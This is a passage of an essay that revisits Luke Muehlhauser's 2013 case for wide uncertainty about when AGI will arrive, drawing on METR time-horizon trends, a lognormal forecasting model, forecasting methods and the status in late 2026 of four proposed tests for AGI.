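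Mark Xu, who also works on AI safety, suggested a way to reconcile them. Each algorithm makes good use of extra computing power only up to a point, and much of a new algorithm's value comes from raising that point. Performance can then keep rising with computing power as long as researchers keep finding such algorithms. This seems right, and it fits the chess results. It makes growth in computing power a good reason to expect rapid progress, but, as Kosoy noted, it doesn't show how much is enough. Biological anchors therefore come closer to meeting the regularity condition than the condition that some level must imply AGI.

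Some simpler hardware forecasts still look reasonable. According to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, Shane Legg predicted in 2009 that AGI would match human abilities between 2025 and 2028, because he thought intelligence depends on computing power. He could see that computing power would grow enormously without a precise estimate of the brain's own.

### METR's time horizons

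The nonprofit METR directly measures what AI systems can do. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

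Progress has been rapid, but the rate has not stayed constant. METR's original estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling about every seven months. Someone who had extended that trend over the next 20 months would have predicted a horizon of

1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours,

about a quarter of the 27 hours that METR found. At the current rate the same calculation gives about 47 hours, which is too high. These comparisons are rough because METR changed the tasks. It had to, since models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tests on coding and optimization. Harder tasks take longer to create and to try out on people, and many important kinds of work have no answer that a grader can easily check. METR finds that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but it cannot measure that improvement as precisely.

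Nobody has shown what time horizon would imply AGI. If the current trend continued, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month (about 170 hours) in under ten months, and to a working year (about 2,000 hours) in 22 months, so the choice between those thresholds moves the date by only about a year. Moravec's and Cotra's estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 100, which moves the date by about 13 years if computing power per dollar doubles every two years.

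It is harder to tell whether progress on software tasks predicts progress on other kinds of work. A model could have a time horizon of a year on software tasks and still be unable to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and an employer would not accept an accountant who succeeds half the time. METR's trend is still a better guide to AGI than chess was, because programming is useful in many jobs and AI research consists largely of software tasks.

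### What could break the trends

Any of these trends could also change direction. In a draft of their 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon gave the example of a man digging a ten-kilometre ditch. At 100 metres a day he will finish in 100 days, or in under five if 20 equally fast diggers join him at the start.

In his 2013 post, Muehlhauser listed eight possible disruptions, which he repeated in the review. Four would delay AGI: an end to Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), a shortage of easy discoveries, the collapse of society, and reluctance to develop it, for example because many people feared the result. The other four would bring it closer: stronger incentives to develop AI, a breakthrough in neuroscience that revealed the brain's own algorithms, human enhancement that made researchers more capable, and quantum computing.

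In July 2013 a prospective donor to MIRI, who thought Muehlhauser's median date of 2065 was decades too late, argued that none of the four delays was likely. On Moore's law, he accepted that programs were harder to write for many processors working at once, but thought that engineers had largely solved this and that computing per dollar would keep improving until it reached distant physical limits. Muehlhauser asked about "dark silicon", the part of a chip that has to stay off to keep the chip from overheating. The donor answered that engineers usually respond to papers about such limits by finding a way around them, such as stacking chips in three dimensions.

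Both were partly right. *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that in the mid-2000s chipmakers could no longer keep lowering voltage, so they could not keep raising clock speeds without chips overheating. They spread the work across more cores and then moved much of it to specialized chips. This worked very well for neural networks, whose calculations are easy to divide up. But power remained a problem, and CSIS now worries that electricity supply could limit progress in AI.

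On the worry that easy discoveries run out, the donor answered that better computers bring more discoveries within researchers' reach. Chess was a hard research problem in the 1980s and would have been an easy one by 2013. The argument fits the following decade well, since much of the progress came from methods that work best with a lot of computing power. That progress does not prove that discoveries are as easy as they used to be, because the field also has far more money and researchers.

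He was less convincing about the collapse of society. He thought only a global collapse would stop a lone hacker from building AGI in a basement, and noted that bitcoin had benefited from the 2008 financial crisis. No collapse has happened, but leading AI systems now depend on huge data centres and a worldwide supply chain for chips. A collapse would disrupt both, so Muehlhauser's worry is better founded now than in 2013.

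The donor asked for an example of an industry that had ignored a revolutionary change because what it had was good enough. Muehlhauser's point about disinclination also included people holding back out of fear. Such fear is much more common than in 2013, but so far it has not stopped companies from building more capable systems. The donor was right about the strength of commercial incentives, though people could still decide to slow down.

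The shift in incentives has mattered most among the changes that would speed up AI progress. By 2015 Muehlhauser thought it might have been under way when he wrote the original post. He cited the Berkeley AI scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that once a technology such as speech recognition is good enough to sell, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, which pays for more research. Russell thought industry had probably invested more in AI in the previous five years than governments had since the field began. Rivalry between countries added to the incentives. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, an article in The Free Press compared it to the Soviet launch of Sputnik, which led the United States to spend heavily on space. Neuroscience, human enhancement and quantum computing have contributed little by comparison.

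The review's list doesn't include AI that speeds up AI research. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* now gives this as a reason not to rule out very short timelines, because each improvement could make the next one come faster. METR's doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, as one would expect if AI had begun to speed up AI research, but heavier spending on computing could also explain the drop.

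## The case for wide uncertainty, and how it has fared

Muehlhauser could not get a date from the surveys or the trends, so he gave two bounds instead. According to Grace's summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, nobody should be confident that human-level AI will take less than 30 years, or more than 100. Counting from 2013, those bounds are 2043 and 2113.

These are limits on how sure people should be, not predictions, so AGI could arrive in 2027 or in 2300 without contradicting them. Which forecasts they rule out depends on how sure "confident" is. If it means at least 70% sure, a forecaster breaks the first limit by giving AGI a 70% chance of arriving before 2043, and the second by giving it a 70% chance of arriving after 2113.

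### What the bounds allow

People in and around MIRI disagreed widely. In July 2013 Muehlhauser told the prospective donor that his median estimate was about 2065, provided science did not come to a general halt. He remembered Yudkowsky's as about 2035, and the donor's date was 2025. Carl Shulman, who was close to MIRI, averaged his last several predictions that year and got 2083.

Muehlhauser did not work out which of these estimates his bounds allow, but a simple model gives an idea. Suppose a forecaster's median wait, counted from 2013, is m years, and the uncertainty around it is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. With a spread of 1 on the natural-log scale, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the real wait is between m/2.7 and 2.7m. The probability of AGI within t years is then

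P = Φ(ln(t / m)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For Muehlhauser's median of 2065, m is 52, and the chance of AGI before 2043 is Φ(ln(30/52)) = Φ(−0.55) ≈ 29%.

The spread of 1 is an assumption, but it seems close to what Muehlhauser believed. In his 2015 review, he gave a 70% interval of 10 to 120 years, which implies a spread of about 1.2 if he left equal probability above and below that range.

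The table applies the model to six forecasts. It treats Ray Kurzweil's date for a machine that passes the Turing test as a median for AGI, and takes Aaronson's "few thousand years" as 3,000.

| Forecaster | Median | Chance before 2043 | Chance after 2113 | Within both bounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective donor | 2025 | 82% | 2% | No |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | 74% | 3% | No |
| Yudkowsky | 2035 | 62% | 6% | Yes |
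| Muehlhauser | 2065 | 29% | 26% | Yes |
| Shulman | 2083 | 20% | 36% | Yes |
| Aaronson | about 5000 | under 1% | over 99% | No |

On this model, any median between about 2031 and 2182 is acceptable. Without the model, the bounds are even looser. They require only more than a 30% chance that AGI comes after 2043 and more than a 30% chance that it comes before 2113. Even an odd forecast with half the probability before 2043, half after 2113 and none in between would meet both conditions.

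Some of the results also depend heavily on the assumptions. If Yudkowsky had been surer of his date, with a spread of 0.5, his chance of AGI before 2043 would have been 73%, which breaks the first bound. If "confident" meant 90% sure, only the 3,000-year forecast would fail. A forecast with a very long median can still pass if the forecaster is unsure enough. For example, someone who thinks every factor of ten between 10 and 10,000 years is equally likely has a median of about 316 years, but gives only a 67% chance that AGI will take more than a century.

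### Why the estimates around MIRI differed

Shulman's date surprised Yudkowsky, who had thought that MIRI's core researchers had already reached rough agreement through discussion. Shulman argued that AI had already benefited from about 60 years of rapid hardware improvement, and that this improvement would probably slow during the century. Big innovations in games, speech, vision and navigation did not seem to be coming much faster than before. Extending those trends suggested that machines would need decades to match people even at many tasks that seemed far easier than AGI.

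Yudkowsky answered that if he learned AGI had taken until 2120 without a great catastrophe, he would conclude that Moore's law had nearly stopped within 10 or 20 years, that academic AI had stagnated, and perhaps that nobody had solved protein folding. Shulman did not think the first of these was far-fetched, since chip features were due to shrink to the size of atoms on about that schedule. Although the two had much the same facts, their median dates for AGI were almost 50 years apart.

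The donor thought Muehlhauser was inconsistent because he distrusted expert opinion and then chose a date in the middle of it. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists surveys up to 2011 with medians from the 2030s to 2085, so 2065 is near the middle of that range, though later than most of the medians. This is not a contradiction, since someone who ignores the experts can still choose a date close to theirs. But the donor was right that the date needed a defence. Muehlhauser referred him to the post, whose arguments support a wide range of dates and give no reason to prefer 2065 to 2045 or 2090.

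Muehlhauser said that no published progress in AI had ever moved his estimate. Only the 2008 financial crisis had, shifting it a little later because leaders' failure to deal with its causes made him expect less economic growth. AlexNet, the neural network whose victory in an image-recognition contest set off the boom in deep learning, was less than a year old when he wrote this. Few people saw how much it mattered, but his case shows that a forecaster can follow a field closely and still treat its most important result as routine.

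### What MIRI would have done with less time

The donor also asked what MIRI would do differently if it expected AGI around 2025. Muehlhauser said that if MIRI had believed this a year and a half earlier, it would have dropped its longer-term investments, including its strategic research and its support for the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that teaches reasoning skills. It would have made the best case it could that AI was very near, taken that case to every wealthy person it knew, spent the money it raised on the best mathematicians willing to work on Friendly AI, and done almost nothing else. He would have cut forecasting too, so MIRI would probably never have published "When Will AI Be Created?" if it had been sure of a near date.

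The donor would have chosen differently, because he expected AGI to come from OpenCog, an open-source project led by Ben Goertzel, and wanted safety researchers to study designs like that one. He thought abstract work on a provably safe machine was worthless until finished, and that there was no time to finish it. Muehlhauser found OpenCog unpromising, so the two would have run quite different programmes even if both assumed a date of 2025. A forecaster therefore needs a view about what kind of AI is coming as well as when, although the exchange with Aaronson had made it look as if disagreements about what to do came mostly from disagreements about dates.

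### Four ways to know more

Muehlhauser thought people could still reduce their ignorance, and he recommended four methods. The simplest is to put numbers on forecasts. Nobody can score "AGI is likely this century", but if a forecaster makes many predictions at 75%, someone can later check whether about three quarters came true. Another is to combine many people's estimates, which cancels some individual errors, though not the ones everybody shares.

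Muehlhauser also recommended naming signposts in advance. Yudkowsky's list of what a late AGI would imply can serve as informal signposts. Academic AI has not stagnated, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's structure. Both count against a late date by Yudkowsky's reasoning.

The last method, decomposition, means breaking a hard question into easier ones. It can mislead. One later forecast asked whether AGI would do most human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043, which happens to be the year of Muehlhauser's first bound. It gave a 60% chance that somebody would invent the algorithms, then 40% that AGIs would learn faster than people, then 16% that running them would be cheap enough. These three steps alone bring the probability down to

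0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 ≈ 4%,

and the forecast had further steps. If each figure were 20 percentage points higher, the answer would be 17%, more than four times as much. None of the three changes would look unreasonable by itself. Decomposition shows where people disagree, but a long chain of steps makes the result very sensitive to a forecaster's general pessimism.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence of how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead tend to be, and found very little in past forecasting exercises. Many forecasts were too vague to score. He asked, for example, whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would fulfil a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which are needed to judge calibration. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they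 claimed 50% confidence but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. Most forecasts couldn't be compared with those of a simple method, so nobody could tell whether the forecasters had been skilful or had picked easy questions. As far as he could tell, no one involved in the best-known exercises ever went back to check the results.

Even where one method did better than another, hardly any study had a design that could show why. This weakens the advice in the 2013 post. It also weakens Muehlhauser's 2015 remark that quantitative trend analysis usually beats expert judgement, because the research behind that remark had many of the same faults.

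The best evidence for the four methods comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, but most questions in his Good Judgment Project looked only one to six months ahead. An earlier project of his asked about periods of up to 25 years, but when he published its results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Accuracy fell towards chance at around five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected. The advice still seems sensible, since writing down a probability takes little effort and lets forecasters learn from the outcome, but nobody has shown that following it makes a 30-year forecast much better.

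### The four tests in late 2026

Muehlhauser's four tests for AGI are a rough measure of AI progress since 2013. Machines have probably reached the level of the easiest, the Turing test. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges talked by text with a person and a machine for five minutes, then had to say which was which. They took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. Muehlhauser's version of the test was harder because it was longer and audio-visual, but a machine had to fool only half the judges to pass.

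The coffee test needs a robot, so advances in language models are little direct evidence of progress on it. In April 2025 the startup Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens in homes they had not been trained in, though the robots were not reliable. Finding the coffee and working an unfamiliar machine is a similar problem, and a solution no longer looks far off.

The academic part of the robot college student test now looks easy. According to Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct the next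 day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Such a result is far beyond what a degree requires. Enrolling and taking classes "in the same way as humans" looks harder, because a robot would also have to manage laboratories and group projects over several years. MIRI listed the tests in apparent order of difficulty, but machines have mastered university mathematics before showing that they can reliably make coffee in a stranger's house.

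The employment test has the best evidence. The research group Epoch AI has tried to automate its own work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders applied the standards they would apply to a colleague. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

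In November Epoch tested newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings.

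This is a small test at one organisation, and an employer's standard is stricter than a vocational exam's. But nearly all of Epoch's work happens on a computer, where AI is strongest. If models cannot yet replace an employee there, they do not pass an employment test that also covers nurses and electricians. However, if the two rounds are comparable, Fable's average rose by 17 points between October and November, so the remaining gap may close soon.

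AGI has not arrived by the employment test, which Muehlhauser preferred, but the answer depends on the definition. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requires only that an AI be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. His definition leaves out physical work, and he notes that most jobs involve more than using a computer. Latent Space reported that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman declared that AGI had arrived when the company launched GPT-6 Astra.

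### The bounds then and now

The second bound was easier to defend. Anyone who was 70% sure in 2013 that AGI would take more than a century needed a reason to rule out most of what could happen in a hundred years of research, and sceptics rarely gave one. Progress since then has made such confidence much harder to justify.

The first bound is more debatable. To break it in 2013, a forecaster needed a median of about 2031 or earlier, and the arguments for such dates were mostly poor. The donor's argument relied on OpenCog, which did not lead to AGI. But Shane Legg's forecast of 2025 to 2028 would also have broken the bound, and it now looks like one of the best of its time. That does not show he was justified in being 70% sure, because nobody in 2013 knew how much computing power would be enough. Muehlhauser's limit therefore seems reasonable given what people knew then.

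It no longer seems reasonable, because the evidence has changed. Thirteen years without AGI should by itself make a forecaster slightly less confident. On the lognormal model, it would have lowered Muehlhauser's chance of AGI before 2043 from 29% to 23%. As late as 2021, a careful forecaster's estimates could still fall well within both bounds. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2060 and about two-thirds this century, in Cold Takes' *AI Timelines*.

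Forecasts then quickly moved earlier. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that the forecasting site Metaculus put the first "truly general AI" in 2049 as of 2021, 2037 as of 2022 and 2033 as of 2023. If these are medians with the same spread as before, counted from the year of each forecast, the chance of AGI before 2043 rose from 40% to 63% to 76%. The Metaculus community would therefore have crossed Muehlhauser's limit in 2023, well before machines did original mathematics.

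A forecaster in late 2026 can reasonably be 70% sure that AGI will come before 2043, even by the employment test, and even more confident that it will come within 30 years. The main reasons for doubt are that physical work may be hard to automate, that AI may be able to do tasks but not reliably, and that governments or companies may decide to slow down.

MIRI's leaders still decline to name a date. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, compared their position to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who helped warn the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have predicted that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. They draw a more urgent conclusion from their uncertainty than MIRI did in 2013, when it thought the uncertainty left time for slow mathematical research aimed at events a few decades away. They now argue that humanity may get no clearer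 warning and should therefore react soon.
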